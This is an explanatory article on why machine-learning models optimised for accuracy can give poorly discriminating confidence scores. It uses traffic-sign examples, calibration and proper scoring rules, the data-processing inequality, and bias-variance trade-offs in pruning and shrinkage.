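# Why a model built for accuracy can give poor estimates of its own uncertainty

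## What is the conflict between accurate answers and built-in uncertainty estimates?

A traffic-sign classifier takes a camera image and returns the name of a sign, along with a score between 0 and 1 that users treat as its confidence. Suppose it receives two photographs of the same 50 km/h sign, one sharp and one taken from so far away that the sign is only a few pixels wide. It returns "speed limit 50" with a score of 0.96 for both. Both answers are right, so counting correct answers doesn't reveal a problem. Over thousands of images, though, the classifier will get low-resolution signs wrong more often than sharp ones, so an engineer who has to decide when a car should act on the answer would want the distant sign to get a lower score.

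An *uncertainty estimate* is a number attached to one answer that gives how likely the answer is to be wrong, or how large its error may be. For a classifier, confidence is 1 minus the chance of error. Many models produce an uncertainty estimate as a by-product. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, can output the share of training examples in the final group that had the label it returns. A neural network classifier usually ends in a layer that turns raw scores into probabilities. A model can give accurate answers and still produce poor uncertainty estimates.

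Michael Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, gave a reason to doubt this. His point is that the two jobs do not necessarily need the same inputs. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help anyone recognise the object in it, but it does suggest a higher chance that the recognition is wrong. Many modelling techniques, he writes, will therefore "eliminate this kind of information during model building in order to reduce variance", and the uncertainty estimate may suffer for it. The argument has three steps:

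1. Information about *input quality* (resolution, blur, lighting and so on) does not improve the answer.
2. Model building removes this information, because removing it reduces variance.
3. Without the information, the model's uncertainty estimate becomes less accurate.

Any one of these claims could be wrong. A network might answer better when it can detect blur. It might keep traces of blur even though its training gave it no particular reason to. Or it might lose them and still produce a decent uncertainty estimate from other clues. Kläs writes only that such information "usually" does not help the answer and that losing it "may" harm the estimate. He does not name the techniques that discard it, and his paper, an overview of the field, reports no experiment to support the argument.

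Kläs names two remedies. One is to use separate models for the answer and the uncertainty, for which Kläs cites a 2009 method by Solomatine and Shrestha from water-resources research. The other is to train a single model for several objectives at once, so that training also rewards good uncertainty estimates.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an estimate *in-model* if it comes from the same model that gives the answer, like the 0.96 above, and *outside-model* if it comes from an independent component. Such a component could be a small program that measures the sharpness of each image and looks up how often the classifier has been wrong at that sharpness. The group's own outside-model design is the uncertainty wrapper, which *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced. An outside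 component can also use data that the classifier never received, which is a separate advantage from recovering information the classifier discarded. For example, *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) mentions rain and darkness as factors that could help with a camera task, and a car may have a rain sensor.

In the same paper, Kläs mentions a more ordinary reason in-model estimates can go wrong. An estimate based on the data used to build the model may be too optimistic about new data, because the model has partly memorised the old data. So an overconfident model is not by itself evidence for his three steps.

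### Three places where uncertainty comes from

Kläs sorts uncertainty by source, following a scheme he proposed with Anna Maria Vollmer. *Model fit* is the error that remains because the learned model is imperfect, and ordinary accuracy tests measure it. *Data quality* covers the additional uncertainty caused by poor input conditions, such as a dirty lens or bad light. *Scope compliance* concerns use outside the setting for which engineers trained and tested the model. His example is a classifier tested on German traffic signs and then used in the United States. A model can also end up out of scope because its original setting changes. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs.

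The conflict belongs to the middle category. An overall error rate averages over high- and low-quality images. Separating out data quality helps explain why accuracy varies within one test set, so an estimator can give a more specific error rate for each image. A model without quality information can use only the average and whatever the image's content reveals about its difficulty.

### Calibration and discrimination

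Testers cannot check an uncertainty estimate against a single answer. If the classifier gives an answer a confidence of 0.8 and the answer is wrong, 0.8 may still have been a good estimate. Testers have to look at many answers together, and they can ask two different questions about them.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. In symbols, with Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the truth and C for the confidence, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

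P(Ŷ = Y | C = c) = c for every c.

A model should be right about four in five of the signs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to measure departures from this, the *expected calibration error*. Testers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A bin with average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.75 has a gap of 0.10.

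*Discrimination* is how well the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 for two right answers and 0.6 and 0.5 for two wrong ones discriminate perfectly, whatever their calibration. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

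A model can be well calibrated and still give the wrong probability in each individual case. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates this with coins. A predictor that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads may do so because the coins are fair, or because it cannot distinguish two kinds of coin with opposite biases. In the second case, if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, heads come up in half of all tosses. The constant 50% prediction is then perfectly calibrated, even though it is off by 40 percentage points for every coin.

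The sign classifier can be in the same position. If it is right on 96% of all its images and gives each one a confidence of 0.96, its expected calibration error is zero. But that confidence is too low for sharp signs and too high for low-resolution ones, and it cannot be used to tell them apart. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that anyone can game the calibration error this way, by reporting the overall accuracy every time.

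*Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs a two-class classifier that is calibrated and has the best achievable accuracy, yet assigns a wrong probability to every input. This is possible because accuracy only requires each probability to fall on the correct side of the decision threshold. Calibration tests also do not detect the loss from lumping together inputs with different true probabilities, called *grouping loss*.

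Improving calibration can make discrimination worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that this happened with label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target "100% this class" with a slightly less certain one. Confidence became better calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

### Scores that register both

The *Brier score* and *log loss* take account of calibration and discrimination together. Let q be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let L be 1 if it turns out right and 0 if not. For one answer,

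Brier score = (q − L)²

log loss = −[L log q + (1 − L) log(1 − q)]

and the score for a test set is the average over its answers. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 earns a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong; the log losses, with natural logarithms, are about 0.11 and 2.30. Log loss has no upper limit, so one wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the average.

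Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best score on average. For the Brier score, if the true probability is p and the stated probability is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero exactly when q = p. Stating a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

On the biased coins, with L now standing for heads, the constant 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that can tell the coins apart and states 90% or 10% scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference is discrimination. A standard decomposition, which *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) uses to compare estimators, makes this explicit:

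Brier score = variance of the outcome − resolution + unreliability.

Unreliability is calibration error. Resolution, a forecasting term unrelated to image resolution, is how far the individual estimates usefully depart from the overall average. For the coins, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 and unreliability is zero. Resolution is zero for the constant forecast and 0.16 for the informed one, so the informed forecast scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If Kläs is right, the damage should appear in the resolution term, because a model that has discarded image quality can still be calibrated on average, but its estimates will vary less with the real risk than they could.

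### When the number decides something

Discrimination matters most in *selective prediction*, where a system answers only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. A self-driving car in dense fog might slow down, or a diagnostic program might pass a scan to a radiologist. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines the usual terms. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers 80 of 100 images and gets 4 of the 80 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

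C. K. Chow showed in 1957 that the best threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, answering is better only when the chance of error is below 10%. The sign classifier's constant confidence of 0.96 implies a 4% chance of error on every sign, so under this rule it would always answer, even on low-resolution signs where the true chance of error may be well over 10%. Changing the threshold does not help, because with constant confidence the system answers either every time or never.

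Recalibration does not solve this problem either. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single constant chosen on held-out data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that this improved calibration but not the ranking of answers, which the system uses to decide which inputs to decline.

### What "variance" means in the argument

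From here on, "variance" means *estimation variance*, as in Kläs's second step, which is how much a fitted model would change if its builders trained it on another sample of the same size. The variance in the Brier decomposition is the spread of outcomes, or how unpredictable the coin is.

It belongs to a standard account of prediction error, which for squared error reads

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error.

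*Bias* is how far the model would be from the truth on average over many such training samples. Irreducible error remains with any model. More training data can lower variance. A more complex model can lower bias but tends to raise variance, so builders try to balance the two.

Another coin example shows how discarding information can reduce error. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone has to estimate that figure from ten tosses. The observed share of heads is unbiased, but it varies from one set of ten to the next, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. Always guessing 50% has no variance and a squared bias of 0.01, so its expected squared error is smaller, even though it ignores the information in the tosses. With a thousand tosses, the observed share would be much more accurate than the fixed guess. Kläs's second step relies on a similar trade-off, in which image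 quality is the information that builders can discard.

### Noise and unfamiliarity

A classifier can be unsure because the image is poor or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call the first kind *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues list lost resolution and poor focus among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. The missing detail leaves several answers plausible, and collecting more images of the same quality does not restore it. One of their examples of epistemic uncertainty is a self-driving system trained mostly on daylight video and then used at night. More training data would help in that case.

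The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not that clear. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can shrink supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss is more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. If the data have ruled out all but two models, and each is certain of the opposite answer, *Position* (2025) explains that epistemic uncertainty is at its highest when defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero when defined by how many models remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category. Such uncertainty is not aleatoric, and no amount of data from the setting where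 the model operates removes it, but one observation of a different kind does.

Explaining the conflict between accurate answers and uncertainty estimates requires only a rough distinction between noise and unfamiliarity. Kläs's example involves noise, because the object is familiar but the picture is bad. Much of the research on neural networks' uncertainty instead tests unfamiliarity, for instance by showing a network objects from classes that weren't in its training data. A low-resolution sign may involve both if the training set held few images like it. An estimator that reliably flags unfamiliar objects may still give a blurred but familiar sign the same score of 0.96 as a sharp one.

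## How can image quality matter for confidence but not for the answer?

Suppose a camera system has to distinguish only two red signs, "stop" and "no entry", which it meets equally often. From each image it extracts one visual signal, which is whether the sign looks like "stop" or "no entry". In sharp images, 90% of the total, the signal matches the true sign 99% of the time. In the other 10%, which have low resolution, it matches only 70% of the time. These rates are the same for both signs.

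The best answer is always the one that the signal indicates. In a low-resolution image the signal is weak, but the other sign has only a 30% chance of being right, so switching to it would make things worse. A classifier that also receives a measurement of image quality therefore gives exactly the same answers as one that doesn't. The accuracy of both is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961.

Image quality does affect how confident a classifier should be. With quality as an input, a classifier can give sharp images a confidence of 0.99 and low-resolution ones 0.70. Without it, the classifier can't tell the two kinds of image apart, so the best it can do is give every answer the average confidence, 0.961. This is calibrated overall, but it is about 3 points too low on sharp images and 26 points too high on low-resolution ones.

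| | Without quality | With quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.0375 | 0.0299 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Error rate after abstaining on 10% of images | 3.9% | 1% |

The Brier scores are easy to check. If the stated confidence equals the true probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Without quality that gives 0.961 × 0.039 = 0.0375. With quality it gives 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.0299. The log loss works the same way, with −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) in place of p(1 − p). (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural ones.)

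Most of the difference comes from the low-resolution images, which make up one in ten. On these images, a confidence of 0.961 gives a Brier score of 0.278 and a log loss of 1.00. A classifier that gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.5 would do better, scoring 0.25 and 0.69, so the stated confidence is worse than no information.

The last row of the table matters most to an engineer. The classifier gets 390 of 10,000 images wrong, and 300 of those errors are on the 1,000 low-resolution images. If the system can decline 1,000 images and its confidence takes quality into account, it declines the low-resolution ones and makes 90 errors on the remaining 9,000, or 1%. With a constant confidence, it can only decline at random, which leaves the error rate at 3.9%. Under the penalties used earlier, 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, the average penalty per image falls from 0.039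 when the system answers every image to 0.019 when it declines the low-resolution ones.

*Beyond calibration* gives a way to account for the loss. It splits the expected score into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss that remains even with the true probabilities. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that get the same confidence. Here that is

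0.9 × (0.99 − 0.961)² + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.961)² = 0.0076,

which is the whole gap between the two Brier scores. Outside a made-up example nobody knows the true probabilities, so the paper estimates a lower bound instead. It divides the inputs that share a confidence into regions and compares how often the outcome occurs in each. The result depends on the choice of regions. Dividing the sign images by sharpness would reveal the entire loss, whereas dividing them by day of the week would reveal none of it if quality doesn't vary over the week. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same method to language models, comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with equal confidence.

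### Quality means nothing without the signal

Image quality can help predict how likely a model is to be wrong without helping to predict the correct answer. Similarly, learning that a witness is short-sighted doesn't help a detective work out who committed the crime. But once the witness has named a suspect, it affects how far the detective should believe the accusation.

In the example, a person who learns only that an image has low resolution should still give "stop" and "no entry" a 50% chance each. If that person also learns that the image looks like "stop", the probability of "stop" is 0.70, where it would have been 0.99 for a sharp image. With Y for the true sign, S for the signal and Q for quality,

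P(Y | Q) = P(Y), but P(Y | S, Q) ≠ P(Y | S).

Image quality is independent of the class, but the two become dependent once the signal is known. This is an exact version of what Kläs observed about resolution.

### What accuracy ignores and proper scores count

Accuracy depends only on which class is most probable, so a drop in that class's probability from 0.99 to 0.70 doesn't affect it. Proper scoring rules depend on how probable the class is, so any change in the true probability affects the score.

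Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved a general version of this. They consider *ideal* forecasts, which state the correct probabilities given the information behind them. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score, additional information always improves an ideal forecast on average, unless that information is independent of the outcome given what the forecaster already has. Image quality is not independent of the sign given the signal, so it has to improve the score.

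They also show that the improvement can vanish when the forecaster supplies only a single number. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bell curves a quantity comes from. One curve is wider, but both have the same 99th percentile. Knowing the result of the toss then helps the forecaster state the whole distribution but not the 99th percentile. The most probable sign is like the percentile, and the confidence is like the distribution.

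The main objection to calling the conflict inevitable is that neural network classifiers usually train on log loss, also called *cross-entropy*, rather than on accuracy itself. Because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, a network that kept track of image quality in the two-quality example would cut its loss by 0.053 nats per image, about a third, without changing any answers. So a conventional training objective already favors keeping the information that, according to Kläs, many techniques discard.

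The strength of that reason depends on the scoring rule and, even more, on the share of poor images. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scoring rules give a forecaster the same incentive to report honestly, but not the same incentive to gather information that takes effort to obtain. In the example, using quality improves the Brier score by 20% and the log loss by 32%. If only 1% of images had low resolution, the gain in log loss would shrink from 0.053 to 0.007 nats per image. Kläs warns that inputs with the most harmful quality problems may be rare in a representative sample and difficult to collect. If so, learning to recognise them would improve the training score only slightly.

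The theorem assumes ideal forecasts, but real models estimate their probabilities from limited data, so an extra input can make their forecasts worse. Developers may also undo the benefit of a proper training loss by then picking the most accurate model. The two sign classifiers would tie on accuracy, so the choice between them would come down to chance or to which was cheaper to run.

### Why later processing can't bring quality back

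If a model does discard quality at some stage, no amount of processing after that stage can recover it. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for a class Y, an input X and a processed version Z that depends on the class only through X:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(Z; Y).

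Here I stands for *mutual information*, which is how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can be measured as a reduction in log loss. Before the camera system has an image, its best forecast is 50% for each sign, with a log loss of 0.693 nats. The signal alone reduces the loss to 0.165, so it carries 0.528 nats of information about the sign. Signal and quality together reduce it to 0.111, so they carry 0.582 nats. If one stage of the classifier passes on only the signal, every later stage has at most 0.528 nats of information about the sign.

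The inequality holds because anyone who has the original data can add the noise themselves and then proceed as if they had only the degraded version, as *On Experiments* (2025) explains. They can therefore do at least as well as someone who never had the original. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves the inequality for the best achievable performance under any loss function. The version with mutual information is the special case for log loss.

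Whether discarding information increases the loss depends on the loss function. In the two-quality example, keeping only the signal doesn't reduce accuracy. Under a strictly proper loss, a lemma in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) implies that a reduced version of the input can do as well as the full input only if both give the same best prediction for every input that can occur. The signal fails that condition on every image, because the best prediction from the signal alone is 0.961, while the best prediction from the full image is 0.99 or 0.70, depending on its quality.

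Turgeman and Tirer note that the inequality applies inside a neural network, since each layer processes the output of the one before. If an early layer produced the same features for a sharp "stop" sign and a blurred one, all the later layers would give the same output for both, and so would any recalibration of the final score, such as temperature scaling. An outside-model estimate avoids this limitation if it measures the original image directly, because the image still contains the information that the early layer discarded.

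The inequality doesn't establish that any particular network has lost quality information. Information missing from a network's last layer may still be present in an earlier one, where an additional component could use it. Processing can also be useful in practice, despite the inequality. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, with finite training data, a suitable reduction of the input can raise accuracy even though it adds no information.

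### When the classes are unequal

The separation between answer and confidence in the two-quality example is exact, but it depends on the two signs being equally common. Suppose instead that 80% of the signs are "stop" and 20% are "no entry", and that everything else stays the same. A low-resolution image now looks like "no entry". By Bayes' rule, the probability that it really is "no entry" is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

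The best answer is "stop", even though the signal is "no entry". "Stop" signs are so much more common that those misread as "no entry" outnumber the "no entry" signs read correctly. In a sharp image, the same signal would make "no entry" 96% likely, so it would be the best answer.

So a classifier with access to image quality should follow the signal in sharp images and always answer "stop" in low-resolution ones. That makes it right on 80% of the low-resolution images, compared with 70% if it followed the signal, and raises overall accuracy from 96.1% to 97.1%. A classifier without access to quality can't treat the two kinds of image differently. When the signal is "no entry", the probability that the sign is "no entry", averaged over both kinds of image, is 86%, so its best policy is to follow the signal every time.

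A signal for the rarer sign is worth following only if its accuracy is higher than the more common sign's share of the total. With accuracies of 70% and 99%, quality therefore affects the best answer when the more common sign makes up between 70% and 99% of the total. Below that range the classifier should always follow the signal, and above it the classifier should always name the more common sign, so in both cases quality affects only the confidence. Unequal penalties for the two kinds of mistake can also make the best answer depend on quality.

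The range from 70% to 99% is wide, and classes in real applications are seldom balanced, so even Kläs's cautious "usually" may be too strong for some tasks. Where quality does improve the answer, accuracy alone is a reason to keep it in the model, which weakens the conflict. But the gain may be small. It is 1 percentage point here, and with these signal accuracies it cannot exceed 2.6 points, whatever the mix of the two signs.

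### When some measurements are better than others

Quality can also affect the answer when a classifier combines several measurements. Suppose it has three independent measurements of a sign that is equally likely to be "stop" or "no entry". Two of the measurements are right 70% of the time and indicate "stop". The third is right 99% of the time and indicates "no entry". A majority vote gives "stop", but the probability of "no entry" is about 95%. Calculating that probability requires knowing which measurement is the more reliable one.

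Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata (2021), in *The information of attribute uncertainties*, tested whether neural networks can learn this kind of weighting. They did so because scientific measurements normally come with error bars, which users of machine learning tend to throw away. They generated curves that bent either upwards or downwards, took 20 points on each curve and added random noise to every point. The noise level was known for each point and varied by up to a factor of 11. The networks were trained to classify which way each curve bent. One network received only the 20 noisy values, while others also received the 20 noise levels.

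At intermediate levels of noise, the networks with error bars classified more accurately and nearly matched a standard statistical fit that weights each point by its precision. No amount of training data the team tried let the network without error bars catch up. An idealised calculation in the paper suggests why the weights matter. Its formulas imply that, at the study's main settings, ignoring the error bars makes the variance of the estimated curvature about four times as large.

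The error bars also improved the networks' confidence estimates. The team compared each network's confidence with the probability of a correct classification from a statistical simulation. After a fixed conversion between the two scales, the mean squared difference was 0.0386 for the network without error bars and 0.0087 or 0.0064 for the networks with them, depending on the input format. The network without error bars also gave high confidence to wrong answers much more often. The conversion was needed because the networks' confidence was higher than the simulation's probabilities, about 0.84 where the simulation gave 0.70. This gap isn't clear evidence of overconfidence, because the simulation allowed for a much wider range of curves than the team had generated, so its probabilities were probably too low.

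The error bars made little or no difference in two situations. When all points had nearly the same noise level, the network without error bars estimated its confidence almost as well as the others (a mean squared difference of 0.0059, against 0.0052 and 0.0026). When the noise followed a Poisson distribution, as it does when an instrument counts random events, all the networks were about equally accurate. The typical size of Poisson noise is roughly the square root of the measured value, so a network can infer it from the value itself. The same could hold for photographs, where a network that has learned to detect blur from the image itself would gain nothing from a separate quality measurement.

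Rodrigues, Abramo and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to astronomy in *The miniJPAS survey quasar selection II*. They trained networks to sort points of light into stars, galaxies, and nearby and distant quasars (very bright galactic centres) from their brightness in 60 colour filters. Too few objects had confirmed identities, so they trained on simulated measurements built from real spectra with realistic noise added. Among faint objects, the error bars raised the share of stars that the network classified correctly from 25% to 63%, and the share of distant quasars from 49% to 77%. Among the brightest objects, where noise is low, no class changed by more than 3 percentage points.

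Both versions of the network also received each object's overall brightness, which roughly indicates how noisy its measurements are. The improvement therefore seems to come from information about which filters are reliable for a given object, rather than about how faint the object is. This weakens the result as evidence about Kläs's example, since low resolution affects a whole image. The evidence also comes from simulations. The survey had only 272 objects with confirmed identities, nearly all bright, so real data could hardly test the gain for faint objects.

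In *Incorporating Measurement Error in Astronomical Object Classification*, Shy, Tak and colleagues (2021) also used error bars, but without expecting any gain in accuracy. They made many copies of a dataset, randomly shifting each measurement by an amount that depended on its error bar, then fitted a classifier to each copy and checked how much the results varied. Of 11,847 objects that an ordinary classifier had labelled as distant quasars, they identified 3,146 as potential misclassifications. They argue that classification "cannot be more accurate" once it takes measurement error into account. This seems to contradict the results of Rodrigues and colleagues, but the two groups used error bars differently. Shy's group used them only to generate the random shifts. No classifier received them as an input, so none could learn to give noisier measurements less weight.

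## Why does discarding such information reduce variance?

Suppose the engineers building the two-sign classifier have 200 training images, 20 of which have low resolution. The signal is "stop" in 10 of the low-resolution images and "no entry" in the other 10. The engineers could use image quality by sorting the images into four groups, one for each combination of signal and quality, and having the classifier return the most common sign in each group.

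This works well for sharp images, because each group has 90 of them and the signal is right 99% of the time. The low-resolution groups have only 10 images each, and the signal is right 70% of the time. By the binomial formula, there is a 4.7% chance that it is right in fewer than five of the 10, and a 10.3% chance that it is right in exactly five. If the classifier breaks ties at random, the chance that it learns the wrong answer for a group is

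0.047 + ½ × 0.103 ≈ 0.099.

A wrong answer cuts accuracy in that group from 70% to 30%. The expected loss is therefore 0.099 × 40, or about 4 percentage points, on low-resolution images and 0.4 points on all images. No gain offsets this loss, because the right answer for a group is the same one the signal alone would have given.

If the engineers ignore quality, they have two groups of 100 images, and the most common sign in each is almost certainly the right one. Pooling the images this way removes estimation variance, because another sample of 200 would lead to the same answers. So Kläs's second step holds for the answer in this example.

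The benefit depends on the data being scarce. With 1,000 training images, each low-resolution group has 50, and the chance of learning the wrong answer falls to about 0.2%. Keeping the quality information then barely reduces accuracy.

### The same choice for confidence

Pooling is a bad way to estimate the confidence, even with 200 images. The engineers can estimate how reliable the signal is at low resolution from the share of the 20 images in which it was right. That share is correct on average but varies between samples, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105. The pooled figure of 0.961 hardly varies, but it is 0.261 too high for these images, which gives a squared error of 0.068, more than six times as large.

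With n low-resolution images, the separate estimate has a mean squared error of 0.21/n. The pooled estimate's is 0.068, ignoring its small sampling error, so pooling is better only with about three low-resolution images or fewer. With 20, separate estimates for sharp and low-resolution images achieve about 85% of the improvement in Brier score that would come from knowing the two rates exactly.

The best trade-off between bias and variance therefore differs between giving an answer and estimating confidence in it. An engineer who must use the same groups for both has to accept either a less reliable answer or a much worse confidence estimate.

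### Why biased probabilities can give good answers

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explained this difference for problems with two classes. Let f be the true probability of one class for a given input, and f̂ the model's estimate of it. The model returns that class if f̂ is above ½. Averaged over training samples, its error rate on that input is

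|2f − 1| × P(f̂ is on the wrong side of ½) + irreducible error.

For a low-resolution image with f = 0.7, this gives 0.4 × 0.099 + 0.30, or about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for a classifier that always follows the signal. The estimate f̂ affects the result only through which side of ½ it falls on, not through its distance from f.

If f̂ roughly follows a bell curve, the chance of landing on the wrong side of ½ depends on how many standard deviations separate its average from ½. A separate estimate from 10 low-resolution images has an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.145, so its average is 1.4 standard deviations above ½. The pooled estimate, from 100 images, has an average of 0.961 and a standard deviation of 0.019, so its average is about 24 standard deviations above. Pooling makes a wrong answer less likely partly by lowering the variance and partly because its bias moves the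 estimate further from ½.

Friedman simulated the effect with the *k-nearest-neighbour* method, which estimates a class's probability as its share among the k training examples most similar to the input. A larger k lowers variance but adds bias, because it includes less similar examples. Only one of the 20 input variables in the simulation determined the class. With 3,200 training examples, the best k was 17 for estimating probabilities and 1,651 for classifying. Increasing the training set from 100 to 12,800 examples, with the best k for each task, only halved the squared error of the probabilities but cut the classification error rate from 16.5% to 1.3%.

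This depended on the two classes being equally common. When Friedman made one class three times as common as the other, a large k pulled every estimate towards 0.75, which is on the wrong side of ½ for members of the rarer class. With 12,800 examples, the best k for classification fell from 7,953 to 9, and the error rate rose to 10.5%. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate before comparing it with ½ lowered the error rate to 1.6%.

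Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, took a different approach. (Kläs cites a shorter version from 2000.) Domingos defined bias and variance for the answers themselves, under *0/1 loss*, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A learning method is biased on an input if the answer it gives for most training samples isn't the best one. Its variance is how often it departs from that usual answer. With two classes, the expected error is

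c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance,

where c₂ is +1 if the method is unbiased on the input and −1 if it is biased. (The factor c₁ depends on how often the method gives the best answer.) Variance therefore raises the error where the usual answer is right and lowers it where the usual answer is wrong.

Both cases occur in the sign example. When the two signs are equally common, the usual answer on a low-resolution image is the best one, so variance only lowers accuracy. In the earlier version, where 80% of the signs are "stop" signs, a classifier that ignores quality always answers "no entry" when a low-resolution image looks like "no entry", even though "stop" is more likely. A less stable classifier would sometimes correctly answer "stop".

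Domingos concluded that classification tolerates more variance than squared-error prediction does, which is nearly the opposite of Friedman's emphasis. He tested k-nearest neighbour on 30 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection for comparing methods. On average, raising k from 1 to 21 increased bias by 4.9 percentage points and reduced variance by only 0.8, so error rose. Domingos took this as evidence against Friedman's suggestion that very large k should help. But he tested k only up to 21, whereas the best k in Friedman's simulation was 57 even with only 100 training examples. At the least, the result shows that reducing variance doesn't reliably improve accuracy. It helps only if the simpler model is still usually right.

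### How three techniques drop image quality

*Pruning a decision tree.* Programs such as C4.5, long the standard one for building decision trees, work in two stages. They first grow a large tree, choosing each split by how much it reduces uncertainty about the class. They then remove splits that don't seem to reduce the error rate. Applied to the 200 images, the process would go roughly like this:

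1. The program splits the images by signal. Of the 100 that look like "stop", 96 are "stop" signs.
2. It splits those 100 by quality. "Stop" is right for 89 of the 90 sharp images and 7 of the 10 low-resolution ones. This reduces the uncertainty by about 0.052 nats per image, so the split looks useful.
3. It checks whether the split reduces errors, for example on images set aside for the purpose. Both branches return "stop", so the number of errors is the same with the split as without it.
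4. It merges the two branches, and every image that looks like "stop" gets a confidence of 0.96.

The reduction in uncertainty is the same quantity as the reduction in log loss on the training images. The program therefore uses one criterion to find the value of image quality and a different one when it discards that information.

In *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, Provost and Domingos (2003) point out that pruning removes both false distinctions, which come from accidents of the training sample, and real ones that improve the probabilities without improving accuracy. They demonstrated this with 100,000 examples of two classes whose values followed overlapping bell curves. The most accurate tree needs only one split, halfway between the curves, and C4.5 with pruning found a close match. Its probabilities were poor because it gave a value just past the split about the same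 probability as one far beyond it. Without pruning, the tree's probabilities followed the true ones closely.

Suppose engineers use *cross-validation* to decide whether a classifier that has the signal should also have image quality. They train both versions on part of the data, test them on the rest, and repeat this with different parts held out. In about four out of five training samples, the classifier with quality gives the right answer for both low-resolution groups, so it behaves identically to the one without. In the others, it is usually less accurate. An engineer who prefers the smaller of two equally accurate models will drop quality almost every time.

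*Shrinkage.* This technique pulls an estimated effect part of the way towards zero, because effects estimated from little data tend to be exaggerated. The effect of low resolution is the difference between the separate estimate for those images and the pooled figure. Shrinking it means taking a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the pooled figure. The mean squared error of the resulting confidence is

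w² × 0.068 + (1 − w)² × 0.0105.

The error in the confidence is lowest, at 0.0091, when w is about 13%, so a little shrinkage improves the confidence, but accuracy benefits from much more. If w is above about 52%, the average stays above ½ even if the signal was wrong in all 20 low-resolution images, so the classifier always follows the signal. Accuracy is therefore the same for all higher weights, including 100%, which removes quality altogether. An engineer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer any weight between 52% and 100%, although the error in the confidence rises from 0.021 to 0.068 over that range.

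### If a proper score chooses the model

All three techniques keep image quality in this example if a proper scoring rule replaces accuracy. For variable selection, the expected Brier score is about 0.031 with image quality and 0.038 without it, even after allowing for sampling error in the estimates. For shrinkage, minimising the Brier score gives a weight near 13%.

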